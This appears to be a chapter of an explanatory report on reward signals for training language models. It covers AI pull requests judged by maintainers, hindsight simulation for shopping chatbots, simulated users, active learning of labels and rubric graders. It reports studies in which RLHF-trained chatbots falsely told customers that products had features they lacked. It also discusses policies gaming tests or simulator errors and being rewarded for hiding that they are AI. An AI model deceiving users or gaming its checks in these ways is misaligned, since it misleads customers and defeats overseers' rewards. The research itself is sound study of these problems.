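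Maintainers have noticed improvement in ordinary work too. De Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, estimates that about 80% of the pull requests to the SwiftTerm project now involve AI. He writes that over the past year, AI fixes went from plainly wrong or superficial to roughly right.

FrontierCode also gives an idea of how much work it takes to write down a maintainer's judgement. Each task took more than 40 hours to prepare, so the 150 tasks in the first version took at least 6,000 hours, or three working years. Preparing a million tasks with the same care would take 20,000 working years.

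In 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, the reference solution differs from the human solution that the project originally merged. Cognition says its reviews frequently found edge cases that the original solutions did not handle.

### What a policy learns from passing tests

A policy rewarded only by tests gets full credit for every passing patch, including those that maintainers would send back. Suppose a careful approach passes the tests 60% of the time, and maintainers would merge 50% of its patches. A hastier approach passes 65% of the time, but maintainers would merge only 25% of its patches. The average rewards are 0.60 and 0.65, so training favours the hastier approach.

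Penalising cost could make this worse. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives the reward for its own coding model as:

R = S − λC

Here S is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, C is the cost of the attempt, and λ is the weight given to cost. If the checks that determine S don't cover documentation, writing it raises C but not S, so the policy loses reward for doing something maintainers want.

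SWE-2's code was more acceptable than that of Kimi K3, the model Cognition started from. On the 100 hardest tasks in FrontierCode 1.1, Kimi K3 scored 44.2% and SWE-2 scored 50.0%. Cognition had added extra instructions to its tasks and used earlier versions of SWE-2 to make its verifiers harder to fool. So training on success or failure can improve qualities that maintainers care about, at least when developers work hard on the checks.

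Another option would be to reward AI when its pull requests are merged, since maintainers already review them, but many maintainers can't keep up. Lamb (2026), who helps maintain Apache DataFusion, reports in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that the project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer and 500 by mid-October. One account opened 12 in under three hours. Lamb still sees a lot of AI-written code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem, and points out that creating a pull request now takes much less effort than reviewing one.

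Real merge decisions also depend on who seems to have written the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked programmers how willing they would be to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed its automatic checks. When the change only added tests, 79.5% were willing if a person had written it and 61.5% if an AI had. Caution may be sensible when nobody can explain the code, but training on these decisions would reward a policy for hiding that it was an AI.

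It is also often unclear why a maintainer rejected a pull request. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that maintainers gave no reason for most of the pull requests they closed or marked as low-quality AI work. The reasons they did give ranged from code that wouldn't build to "looks AI to me".

### After the merge

A merge is an expert's approval, not a real-world outcome, because even a careful maintainer decides before anyone knows how the code will behave over the following months.

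The difference is easiest to see when a patch is meant to produce a measurable improvement. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged patches in which coding agents had tried to make software faster. Nine produced no significant gain or made the software slower. Most of the tests merged with the patches also passed on the original, slow code, so they provided no evidence that the patches worked.

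Other problems take longer to appear. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) followed code in 182 projects and found that agents' contributions later needed more corrections than people's and introduced more security weaknesses. Agents and people may have worked on different kinds of task, which could explain some of the gap. Agents' code created a larger maintenance burden in projects that merged more code without review, which suggests that reviewers may catch some of these problems.

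A lab could reward code that lasts, much as Cursor rewards edits that users keep, but the results would depend on what the lab counts. *Will It Survive?* (2026) cites evidence that lines written by agents disappear at about the same rate as lines written by people, even though the agents' lines need more corrections. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) argues that findings about how long agents' code lasts can depend on choices such as how long researchers follow the code and whether they compare it only with other code in the same project.

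## Shopping advice judged after a simulated purchase

A lab that wants to reward code for working well over the next year has to wait a year for the result. Alternatively, it could simulate the result and ask for a judgement afterwards. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *RLHS* with chatbots that advise shoppers. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, an AI model plays the customer, decides what to buy, finds out whether the purchase was good and only then judges the chatbot.

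Simulation also avoids an ethical problem, because a chatbot that learned from real purchases would lead many people to buy the wrong television before its advice improved.

### An 8K television that isn't in stock

In one test case, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. The shop offers option A at $1,021, option B at $1,816 and option C at $1,486. The customer can see only the prices, while the chatbot can also see the specifications. All three televisions are 4K, which is less sharp than 8K.

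A chatbot trained on judgements made at the end of the conversation told the customer that options A and C were both 8K. The customer chose A, pleased that it was $465 cheaper than C. A chatbot trained with hindsight replied that none of the three options was 8K, and the customer bought nothing.

Liang and colleagues scored the results with a measure they call true utility:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing
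- −1 if the customer buys something without the required feature
- 1 if the customer buys something with the feature

If the customer also cares about price, the score for a suitable purchase is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A $1,000 purchase scores 0.8 if the cheapest suitable product cost $800.

The customer who bought the 4K television therefore scores −1 and the one who bought nothing scores 0, even though the first customer is probably happier at the end of the conversation.

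### Foresight and hindsight

The *foresight value* of a conversation is how well the customer expects things to turn out, given what they believe after it. The *hindsight value* is how well things should turn out according to information the chatbot can't change, such as the shop's product data. In both cases, the customer acts on what the chatbot told them.

In the paper's notation, with the time subscripts left out:

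V→(zᴴ) = average of EU(s, zᴴ), with s drawn from bᴴ(s | zᴴ)

V←(zᴴ) = average of EU(s, zᴴ), with s drawn from Pᵂ(s | zᵂ)

V→ is the foresight value and V← is the hindsight value. The state of the world, s, includes which televisions are really 8K. zᴴ is the customer's state of mind after the conversation, and EU(s, zᴴ) is the expected utility if the customer acts on zᴴ in state s.

The formulas differ only in where s comes from. In the foresight formula, it comes from bᴴ, the customer's beliefs, which the chatbot has just influenced. In the hindsight formula, it comes from Pᵂ, the predictions of a *world model*, a system for forecasting what happens next. These predictions depend on zᵂ, the world model's information, which can leave out the conversation.

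Suppose the customer is 90% sure that the chatbot is telling the truth about option A. Buying it then seems to be worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

| Chatbot's answer | Customer's choice | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Option A is 8K" | Buys A | 0.8 | −1 |
| "None of them is 8K" | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |

Training on foresight favours lying rather than honesty, because a chatbot can raise the foresight value by making the customer more optimistic as well as by helping them choose well. When the shop has nothing suitable, the chatbot can raise that value only by making the customer more optimistic. Training on hindsight favours honesty.

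The chatbot's incentive to lie depends on the customer's trust. If the customer believes the chatbot with probability q, buying seems to be worth 2q − 1, so lying gains nothing once q falls to 50%. People who trust the chatbot are therefore the most exposed to this kind of training.

### From conversation to training

The method has five steps:

1. A simulated customer with a particular requirement talks to the chatbots of two shops.
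2. After each conversation, the customer chooses one of three products or decides not to buy.
3. The world model reveals the result, such as whether the television is 8K.
4. The customer decides which shop gave better service.
5. The training algorithm makes the preferred kind of conversation more likely.

Ordinary RLHF skips the third step, so the customer compares the shops without knowing how the purchases turned out.

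The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, small Meta models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. A much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and simulated the results. For each chatbot, Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation. They tried both standard reinforcement learning with a reward model and *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which adjusts the chatbot to fit the comparisons without a reward model.

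The products included laptops, phones and refrigerators, each with eight features. The version published in July 2026, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), also covers restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. It reports substantial improvements over RLHF.

No person labelled any of the training data. People would have needed about 920 hours to make the 11,000 comparisons at five minutes each. Generating the data took a little over two days of computing.

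### Higher ratings and worse purchases

As Llama-2-7B trained on immediate judgements, its simulated customers became more satisfied and made worse purchases. With standard reinforcement learning, satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. Since no purchase can score below −1, at least 71% of the customers must have bought something without the feature they needed.

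With hindsight, true utility rose to 0.18 and satisfaction was 0.41. A company that looked only at satisfaction would have chosen the first chatbot.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), by the same group, examined how RLHF had changed the chatbots. The researchers took the cheapest product in each scenario and varied the information they gave the chatbot about the feature the customer wanted. When the product lacked the feature, Llama-3-8B claimed the product had it 11.8% of the time before RLHF and 67.9% afterwards. When the product data didn't mention the feature, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

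The training didn't seem to make the model much more confused about the facts, but its claims to customers became less closely tied to its beliefs. The researchers estimated those beliefs from the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice answers.

Simulated customers don't prevent this kind of deception if they judge a sales pitch before seeing the product. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to write pitches that such customers preferred. Real people preferred the trained Llama model's pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), so the sales skill carried over to humans. But the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, a 14% relative increase but only about three more misleading pitches per thousand.

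There is some evidence of the same problem outside simulations, besides the GPT-4o update that flattered its users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined user feedback on Anthropic's Claude and found that conversations with moderate or severe potential to weaken people's control over their own lives, in ways they would regret, got thumbs-up ratings more often than average. The paper notes that this could reflect either approval that wouldn't last or a lasting wish to let someone else decide, but a thumbs-up at the end of a chat can't show which.

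### Two hundred people go shopping

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people recruited online. Both versions had trained with DPO, one on immediate judgements and the other on judgements made with hindsight. Each participant got a shopping requirement, could ask about the feature or the price, and read replies that the chatbot had generated in advance. They then decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Those who bought something learned whether it met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

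| Measure | Ordinary RLHF | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings differ by only 0.05. If that gap were real, a company would need about 6,200 customers per chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and it would then pick the worse chatbot. The later ratings differ so much that about 25 customers per chatbot would be enough. Waiting for the outcome can therefore reduce human work and help the company pick the better chatbot, at least when the outcome is as clear as a missing feature.

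The 200 participants saw only ten scenarios in total. The RLHF chatbot gave false information in eight of them and the hindsight chatbot in none. The statistical tests assume the participants are independent, but 10 people who read the same false reply are likely to make the same mistake. The hindsight chatbot did better in most scenarios, so the direction of the result is fairly convincing, but the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest (0.00000004 for true utility).

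The shoppers also weren't spending their own money. They earned $1.10 for about five minutes of work and had to imagine needing an 8K television. A disappointed customer who had really spent $1,021 might be much angrier than someone playing that role.

### The cheaper dishwasher

People who bought nothing learned nothing new before their second rating, so they couldn't find out if the chatbot had hidden a suitable product. The main version of the training method, *partial hindsight*, has the same gap, because the simulated customer learns about the product they bought but not about the others.

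In an example from Liang and colleagues, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Both options had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight described A as the only suitable model, and the customer bought it. The dishwasher did what the customer needed, so the purchase looked fine in partial hindsight, even though the customer had overpaid by $180. Under the utility formula, the purchase scored 770 / 950 = 0.81 instead of 1.

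A second version, *oracle hindsight*, gives the customer full information. Here a simulation can be better than reality, because it can show how both dishwashers would have worked, provided that it models both accurately. A real buyer rarely finds out about the one they didn't choose.

### Does the simulator have to be right?

Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator can remove the incentive to deceive even if it makes mistakes, because those mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot says. They tested this by replacing the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model. The smaller model simulated outcomes less accurately, but true utility reached 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the large simulator and −0.71 for immediate judgements.

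The argument works well when the simulator's mistakes are random. Suppose it reports the wrong result 20% of the time. Buying an unsuitable television then earns 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6 on average, which is still worse than the 0 for buying nothing. Honest advice earns more on average as long as the simulator is right more than half the time, although the mistakes mean that training needs more examples.

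Consistent mistakes are more dangerous. If the simulator classified every television over $1,400 as 8K, a chatbot could earn the full reward by steering customers to option C at $1,486. It could learn which products the simulator overrates over thousands of conversations, without ever influencing the simulator. Independence removes the reward for talking up a product, but it doesn't prevent this kind of reward hacking.

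A simulator can also share the chatbot's mistakes. The 7-billion-parameter model could expose the chatbot's lies partly because, as *Machine Bullshit* suggests, RLHF mainly changes what a model reports and does less damage to its knowledge. But if a medical chatbot called a dangerous dose safe because its underlying model had learned that error, a simulator built from the same model would probably show the patient recovering.

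The independence condition is easy to meet in a shop because the customer can only choose A, B, C or nothing. The simulator needs to know only that choice, so developers can leave the conversation out of its prompt. But if a chatbot writes a business plan, the simulator has to read the plan to predict how the business will do. A confident, well-written plan could then make the simulator too optimistic, which is the problem hindsight was meant to solve.

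The shopping outcomes were also unusually simple, because each depended on entries in a product table. A program with no world model could have looked up whether option A was 8K. The experiments are good evidence that judging after the outcome reduces deception, but weaker evidence that language models can simulate outcomes nobody has written down.

### Simulated customers and real ones

In the training comparisons, Llama-3.1-70B gave the feedback that people would normally give in reinforcement learning from human feedback. To check whether it judged as people do, Liang and colleagues gave each of ten training scenarios to 30 people. The model's preferred shop matched the majority's choice in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time.

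With only ten scenarios, a model that agreed with the majority 74% of the time would still match it on all ten about once in 20 tries. A majority vote also hides disagreement between customers. And the right answer was fairly obvious once customers knew whether the television was 8K.

Simulated users are less reliable in more open conversations. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant with different simulated users and tested three versions with 283 people doing writing tasks. Training with a language model told to play a user raised the assistant's score with that simulated user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people preferred the trained assistant to the original only 51% of the time, no better than chance.

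A simulator that had learned from real users' messages worked better. People preferred the assistant trained with it to the original 58% of the time. Making this simulator larger improved the assistant further on a test built from real conversations, but making the role-playing simulator larger didn't help significantly. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently without behaving more like a person. Real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated.

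*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. The best simulator scored 76 out of 100 for resemblance to people, while groups of people compared with each other scored 93. The simulated users were too cooperative, gave too much information at once and rated the service too generously.

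Generous ratings wouldn't matter much in the shopping experiments if they favored both shops equally, because training used only the comparison between them. The simulated customers' lack of frustration could matter more, because if they calmly accept bad answers, training does little to make those answers less common.

UserLM-8B also learned from real messages, but it scored only 62 in the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, below many general-purpose models. This is hard to reconcile with the success of Suh and colleagues' simulator. They used a larger model, which may explain some of the difference, and people may behave differently with customer service than in an ordinary chat. Suh and colleagues also measured whether their simulator produced a better assistant, and it may not need to resemble people in every way to do that.

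*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate on retail tasks varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulated customers represented speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English least well. A chatbot trained on simulated customers could therefore serve some groups worse, and tests with the same simulated customers wouldn't reveal it.

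Developers might not notice these faults from the reward either. *UserProxyBench* (2026) checks whether simulated users follow their instructions, and found that the most common failure barely affects the reward of the agent they talk to. In one example, a simulated customer gives a phone number before the agent asks for it, so the agent gets no practice at asking.

### Looking further ahead

*CollabLLM* (2025) scores a reply by simulating how the rest of the conversation might go, rather than a single purchase. This rewards a useful question even if it delays the answer. AI graders rated the trained model's interactivity 46% higher on average than that of the alternatives, and its task performance was 18.5% higher. The score doesn't account for anything that happens after the conversation ends.

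In *Beyond Reactive Safety*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to simulate how a chatbot's advice affects society. A language model reads the advice and predicts a chain of possible consequences, sometimes years ahead. It also describes how these events would affect particular groups, such as small business owners. The chatbot rewrites its advice in response and is trained to prefer the rewritten version. The team reports an average win rate above 70% against strong alternatives on three safety tests.

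The judge was another language model, GPT-4o, so the win rates measure its approval of the advice, not whether the predictions were correct. The simulator also reads the chatbot's answer, so the independence condition doesn't hold. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't model how uncertain each chain of events is. Of the errors they examined in the predicted chains, 72% were causal inconsistencies, or links between causes and effects that didn't make sense.

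They also tested the simulator on a disguised version of the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's software detected official tests and reduced emissions during them. The simulator predicted an investigation and a public outcry. The team had removed the names and dates, but a model that has read the news could still recognise the case, because software that detects emissions tests is so distinctive. Similar leaks make forecasting models look better than they are.

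Errors add up over a long chain of predictions. If each prediction is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, a chain of five is entirely right 59% of the time and a chain of ten 35%.

Stopping early causes a different error. Liang and colleagues proved a limit on how much an evaluator can miss by seeing only the first N steps after the conversation:

largest error = γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

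Here γ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before. When γ is small, the error shrinks quickly as the simulation gets longer. But if each step is a month and γ is 0.99, the error after simulating 12 months can still be up to 88% of the range of possible utility. The formula also covers only what happens after the simulation stops, not mistakes in the part the evaluator sees.

For the woman with $20,000 to invest, the simulator would have to generate next year's share prices. Simulating thousands of years would take hours and would average out the luck in returns. But if the simulator used a 12% annual return for technology shares because that was their return in its training data, the adviser would learn to recommend them to almost everyone. The adviser could do this without lying, and every simulated client would be satisfied in hindsight.

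## Getting the same training from fewer human comparisons

A developer who doesn't trust simulated customers can keep using people and ask them fewer questions. Many comparisons in ordinary RLHF add almost nothing. If a reward model already gives a correct answer a 99% chance of beating gibberish, another label confirming this barely changes the model. *Active learning* means having people judge the cases that would change the model most. This lowers the share of episodes that a person has to judge, which is one of the terms in the formula for human hours.

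*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) cut the number of labels tenfold, compared with the two- to fivefold savings it cites from earlier work. It builds on *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), which also used uncertainty to choose comparisons, but trained only the reward model on the labels and kept the language model fixed.

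### Four ways to collect labels

Asghari and colleagues started from Gemma, a 9-billion-parameter language model trained by imitation but not yet with RLHF. Each label was a choice between two answers to the same prompt, and the labels arrived in batches of 64. The team compared four set-ups.

| Set-up | Answers in each comparison | When the policy changes |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two random answers from the original model | After all the labels are in |
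| Periodic | Two random answers from the latest policy | Every 400 batches (25,600 labels) |
| Online | Two random answers out of 16 from the current policy | After every batch |
| Information-directed | The two answers out of 16 whose comparison is most uncertain | After every batch |

In the offline set-up, labels go out of date as the policy improves, as Christiano and colleagues found in Pong. Periodic collection reduces this problem, but the developer has to retrain both models from scratch each time. In the online set-up, the developer slightly adjusts the existing models instead, so it is practical to update them after every 64 labels.

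### When the reward heads disagree

A reward model ends in a *head*, a small network that turns the language model's internal representation of an answer into a score. A score from a single head doesn't show whether it is based on thousands of similar labels or on none. For the information-directed set-up, Asghari and colleagues added 100 more heads, which made the reward model less than 5% larger.

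Each extra head adds the outputs of two parts that start with random settings, only one of which is then trained on the labels. Training pushes the heads towards similar predictions for familiar kinds of answers, but their random differences remain for unfamiliar ones. Disagreement between the heads is therefore a rough measure of the uncertainty that more labels could reduce.

The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs. For every pair, each head gives a probability that the first answer would win. The algorithm then picks the pair with the highest variance:

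variance = average of (one head's probability − the average probability)²

One of the team's prompts asks whether a comment about water-rich foods expresses a positive or a negative sentiment. Before any training on labels, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral". Suppose there were only four heads, with these probabilities for the first answer:

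| Pair | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Positive." or "Positive sentiment." | 50% | 55% | 45% | 50% | 50% | 0.00125 |
| "positive" or "Neutral" | 90% | 80% | 20% | 10% | 50% | 0.125 |

For the first pair, all four heads predict close to 50%, because the two answers mean the same thing and a person's choice between them would be close to random. Whichever answer the person picked, each head's penalty would be between 0.6 and 0.8. For the second pair, the heads differ on which answer they predict is right. If the person picks "positive", the penalty is about 0.1 for head 1 and 2.3 for head 4, so training changes head 4 a lot. A single head that predicted the average would give 50% for both pairs, so its predictions couldn't distinguish them.

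The algorithm chooses which answers to compare but takes prompts in random order, so it still uses labels on prompts that the policy already handles well. Asghari and colleagues leave the choice of prompts to future work.

Agreement between heads can also be misleading, because they all use the same internal representation. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews evidence that reward models built on one pretrained model tend to share its blind spots. If every head scored confident stock tips as good advice, the variance would be low and the algorithm would rarely request human comparisons of them. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measure uncertainty without extra heads in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using how well past comparisons cover a new pair. But their method also takes its description of each pair from a language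 model, so it could have similar blind spots.

### A nudge that keeps training from collapsing

In earlier versions of online RLHF, the policy improved for a while and then got much worse, which Asghari and colleagues call "tanking". They prevented this with a small change to the signal that makes each answer more or less likely:

signal = probability that this answer beats the other − 0.5 + ε

The last term, ε, is a small positive number called an *affirmative nudge*. Suppose the reward model gives answer A a 70% chance of beating answer B. Without the nudge, the signals are +0.2 for A and −0.2 for B. With a nudge of 0.05, they become +0.25 and −0.15, so training pushes A up harder than it pushes B down.

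A plausible reason the nudge helps is that making a bad answer less likely doesn't determine what replaces it, and the replacement could be worse. Asghari and colleagues don't fully explain this, but they show that the nudge worked better than slowing training or returning to an earlier version of the policy.

Theoretical work on similar algorithms offers some support. If a policy learned only from fresh, unselected samples of its own answers, adding a constant to every signal would make no difference on average, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 100%. But the constant matters when the samples come from elsewhere. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that softening negative signals this way pulls the policy towards the answers in the sample, at some risk to performance. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) shows that a constant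 shift can make a policy more cautious where it has little data. These results probably apply to Asghari and colleagues' algorithm, because it trains mostly on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers out of each 16 rather than on a random sample.

### Ten times fewer labels

The information-directed set-up needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the offline set-up's performance with 200,000. The team measured performance by how often each policy's answers beat the original model's on 1,000 new prompts. Collecting labels online helped even with random pairs, and choosing the pairs helped further.

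Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels would do the work of a billion, a thousandfold saving. Nobody has tested this. They fitted a curve to the results of each method and extended it:

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n / a)⁻ᵇ

Here n is the number of labels, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The projection extends the offline curve from 200,000 labels, where the data end, to a billion, which is 5,000 times as many. It is also very sensitive to b, which determines how quickly a method improves. For the saving to grow from tenfold at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed method as for the offline one. If it were 1.5 times as large, the saving at a million labels would be about 70-fold, and if the two values were equal, it would stay at tenfold.

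The study's main weakness is that no person made any of the choices. A reward model replaced the human labellers. It was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, and trained on real human feedback. For each pair, it calculated a probability with the standard formula for paired comparisons, and the team used that probability to draw a choice at random. The same simulator also judged the final policies. The newsletter article *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP* also cautions that the whole study depends on a single simulator.

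Asghari and colleagues argue that a simulator much larger than Gemma produces choices complex enough for the results to carry over to people. This is a reasonable response to the worry that the task was too simple. But the simulated choices follow exactly the formula that the learning algorithm assumes, and they all come from one consistent set of preferences. Real labellers get tired and disagree with each other, as the physicians who rated visits in Nairobi did.

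Using a simulator also hides some of the human work. The team developed its algorithms by trial and error, testing versions on 1,000 prompts. With human judges, each test would take 1,000 comparisons, so testing 20 versions would use as many labels as the training itself.

The most informative pairs may also take longer to judge. For a prompt about a 1933 order against hoarding gold, the lowest-variance pair was two nearly identical sentences, while both answers in the highest-variance pair were several paragraphs long. If people took three times as long to judge the chosen pairs as random ones, needing a tenth as many labels would reduce their hours by only 70%.

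### Uncertain cases aren't always the useful ones

Other experiments found that choosing the most uncertain pairs can be worse than choosing at random. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of choosing pairs, with an AI judge providing the labels. Training on random pairs raised the model's average benchmark score by 0.046, while training on the most uncertain pairs raised it by only 0.016. The paper's two new methods, which select pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, raised it by 0.120 and 0.127. With these methods, 5,000 to 10,000 labels worked better than 60,000 labels on random pairs.

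The conflict with Asghari and colleagues may come from how the two teams used the labels. Melikidze and colleagues trained their model with DPO, which learns directly from the labelled pairs, so each pair has to be both worth asking a judge about and useful to train on. A judge's choice between two strong answers can be informative, but the model gains little from learning to avoid the slightly weaker one. Asghari and colleagues instead used uncertain pairs to improve a reward model, then trained the policy mostly on pairs with a large gap in predicted reward, which needed no new labels. They also tried versions without a reward model and found them uncompetitive.

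This can't be the whole explanation, though. When Melikidze and colleagues trained a reward model on the labels, labeling the most uncertain pairs still gave no clear improvement over labeling random ones.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent benefit from active selection either, which made each cycle of labelling and training take about 20 times as long. The study also used DPO, with models of up to 7 billion parameters, and tested only one selection method, which didn't use disagreeing heads. The saving therefore isn't guaranteed, but a slower cycle could be well worth it when each label takes a day of an expert's time instead of a quick reply from an AI judge.

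A maze experiment shows more clearly why uncertainty can be a poor guide to which rewards to label. In *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026) took recordings of movement through simulated mazes and hid all the rewards. Their algorithm chose which rewards to reveal, trained a reward model on those to predict the rest, and trained a policy.

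In the largest maze, the algorithm had to reveal the rewards for only 0.09% of positions to reach 90% of the performance possible with every reward revealed. Random selection needed 2.70%, 30 times as many. With about 4 million recorded moves in the dataset, the algorithm needed roughly 3,600 labels and random selection roughly 108,000. Choosing the most uncertain positions needed 2.52%, only slightly less than random selection, because a position can be uncertain without being on any route worth taking.

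Zhang and colleagues therefore multiplied each position's uncertainty by an estimate of how readily it leads to places with high rewards. The saving was smaller against better competitors. To reach 95% of full performance on three of their tasks, including the largest maze, the best alternative needed 1.6 to 4.3 times as many labels as the algorithm. The rewards also came from the simulation, so no person had to judge anything.

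### Faster labels for robot videos

Developers can also save human work by making each label quicker to give. In *ARM*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this for videos of a two-armed robot folding towels. People usually mark exactly when each stage of the task begins and ends. Mao and colleagues asked them only whether the robot had moved closer to finishing, moved further away or made no progress.

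In a test with five people, this raised the number of video samples labeled per eight-hour shift from 100 to 250. A model trained on these labels could label more than 400,000 samples in eight hours. The team used the model's scores to give more weight to the useful parts of the recordings when training the robot, which then succeeded in 99.4% of trials, compared with 62.1% for a robot that imitated all the recordings.

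The simpler labels also captured setbacks and recoveries, such as a robot dropping a towel and picking it up again. The stage markings missed these because they listed only completed stages. Replacing the older labels and reward model raised the success rate from 78.5% to 92.3%, with the rest of the training method unchanged.

This worked because anyone watching the video can see whether the towel is closer to being folded. Asking someone whether investment advice has moved a client closer to a comfortable retirement would be just as quick, but they would have no results to judge from yet.

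### Twenty thousand outcomes

Asghari and colleagues simulated only approval labels. If each label had required judging an outcome instead, choosing the labels well would still have reduced the number needed, but each could have taken far longer to judge.

| Labels | One minute each | One working day each |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 3,300 hours (1.7 working years) | 1.6 million hours (800 working years) |
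| 20,000 | 330 hours (2 months) | 160,000 hours (80 working years) |

At $100 an hour, the 80 working years would cost $16 million instead of $160 million. A large AI company could afford $16 million, so a tenfold saving might determine whether it judged outcomes carefully at all. But a label that takes a day requires 480 times as much work as one that takes a minute, far more than a tenfold saving can offset.

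The labeller already needs to judge only a fairly small share of the answers. For every 64 labels, the online and information-directed algorithms generate 2,048 answers and show the labeller 128 of them, or one in sixteen. The reward model scores the rest.

Active learning can prolong training when outcomes are slow to appear, because the algorithm needs the labels from one batch before it can choose the next. In batches of 64, 20,000 labels take 313 rounds. Training would last at least 313 days if each outcome took a day to appear, or 313 years if each took a year. The maze algorithm learns from each label before choosing the next, so its 3,600 labels would take about ten years at one day each. With enough observers, someone who chose all 108,000 at random could collect them in a single day.

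Requesting comparisons in larger batches reduces the time spent waiting for labels. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) describes an algorithm that collects attempts until the information in them has grown by a fixed proportion, then sends out the most useful comparisons together. In a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart, with a program supplying the preferences, this worked as well as asking for labels in every round and needed far fewer labels.

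If each round doubled the total number of labels, starting from 64, reaching 20,000 would take ten rounds instead of 313. That would make it quite practical to train on outcomes that appear within a week, but not on outcomes that take a year.

Choosing cases well also doesn't remove luck from the outcomes. Suppose the reward heads disagreed about two pieces of medical advice, and a clinic compared one patient who followed the first with one who followed the second. If 3.8% of patients weren't better after one kind of advice and 4.3% weren't after the other, as in the Nairobi phone calls, both patients would feel better in about 92% of such pairs. When only one patient felt better, that patient would have followed the better advice about 53% of the time.

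## Professional work graded by rubrics and AI graders

Active learning reduces the number of answers experts have to judge, but each judgement still applies only to the answers the expert has seen. An expert can instead write a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a good answer to a question should meet, so that an AI grader can check every later answer to that question.

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot about a baby with a fever. A doctor's rubric might award 5 points for warning that a baby under three months needs urgent care, 3 for asking how old the baby is and 2 for explaining how to take a temperature. It might subtract 5 for recommending aspirin, which can be dangerous for children. An answer that gives the warning and explains how to take a temperature, but also recommends aspirin, gets 5 + 2 − 5 = 2 of the 10 available points, or a reward of 0.2.

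### Criteria from 262 physicians

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, tests medical advice this way. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, according to National Law Review's *HealthBench*, or about ten per conversation. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries, as Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reported. The conversations cover 26 specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

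If each criterion took ten minutes to write, the whole set would take about 8,100 hours, or four working years. If a lab then trained a model on the conversations, with 100 attempts at each, physicians who spent 30 seconds checking each criterion on each attempt would need about 40,500 hours, or 20 working years, for that one run. An AI grader could do the checking instead, and the lab could reuse the criteria for its next model.

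This works only if the grader applies the criteria as a physician would. OpenAI's original grader was GPT-4.1. *MeditronFO* (2026) compares a newer open model, Gemma-4-31B, with physicians on 29,511 judgements. The model's agreement with the physicians scored 0.698, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the physicians' agreement with each other scored 0.672. By this measure, the model could stand in for a physician about as well as another physician could.

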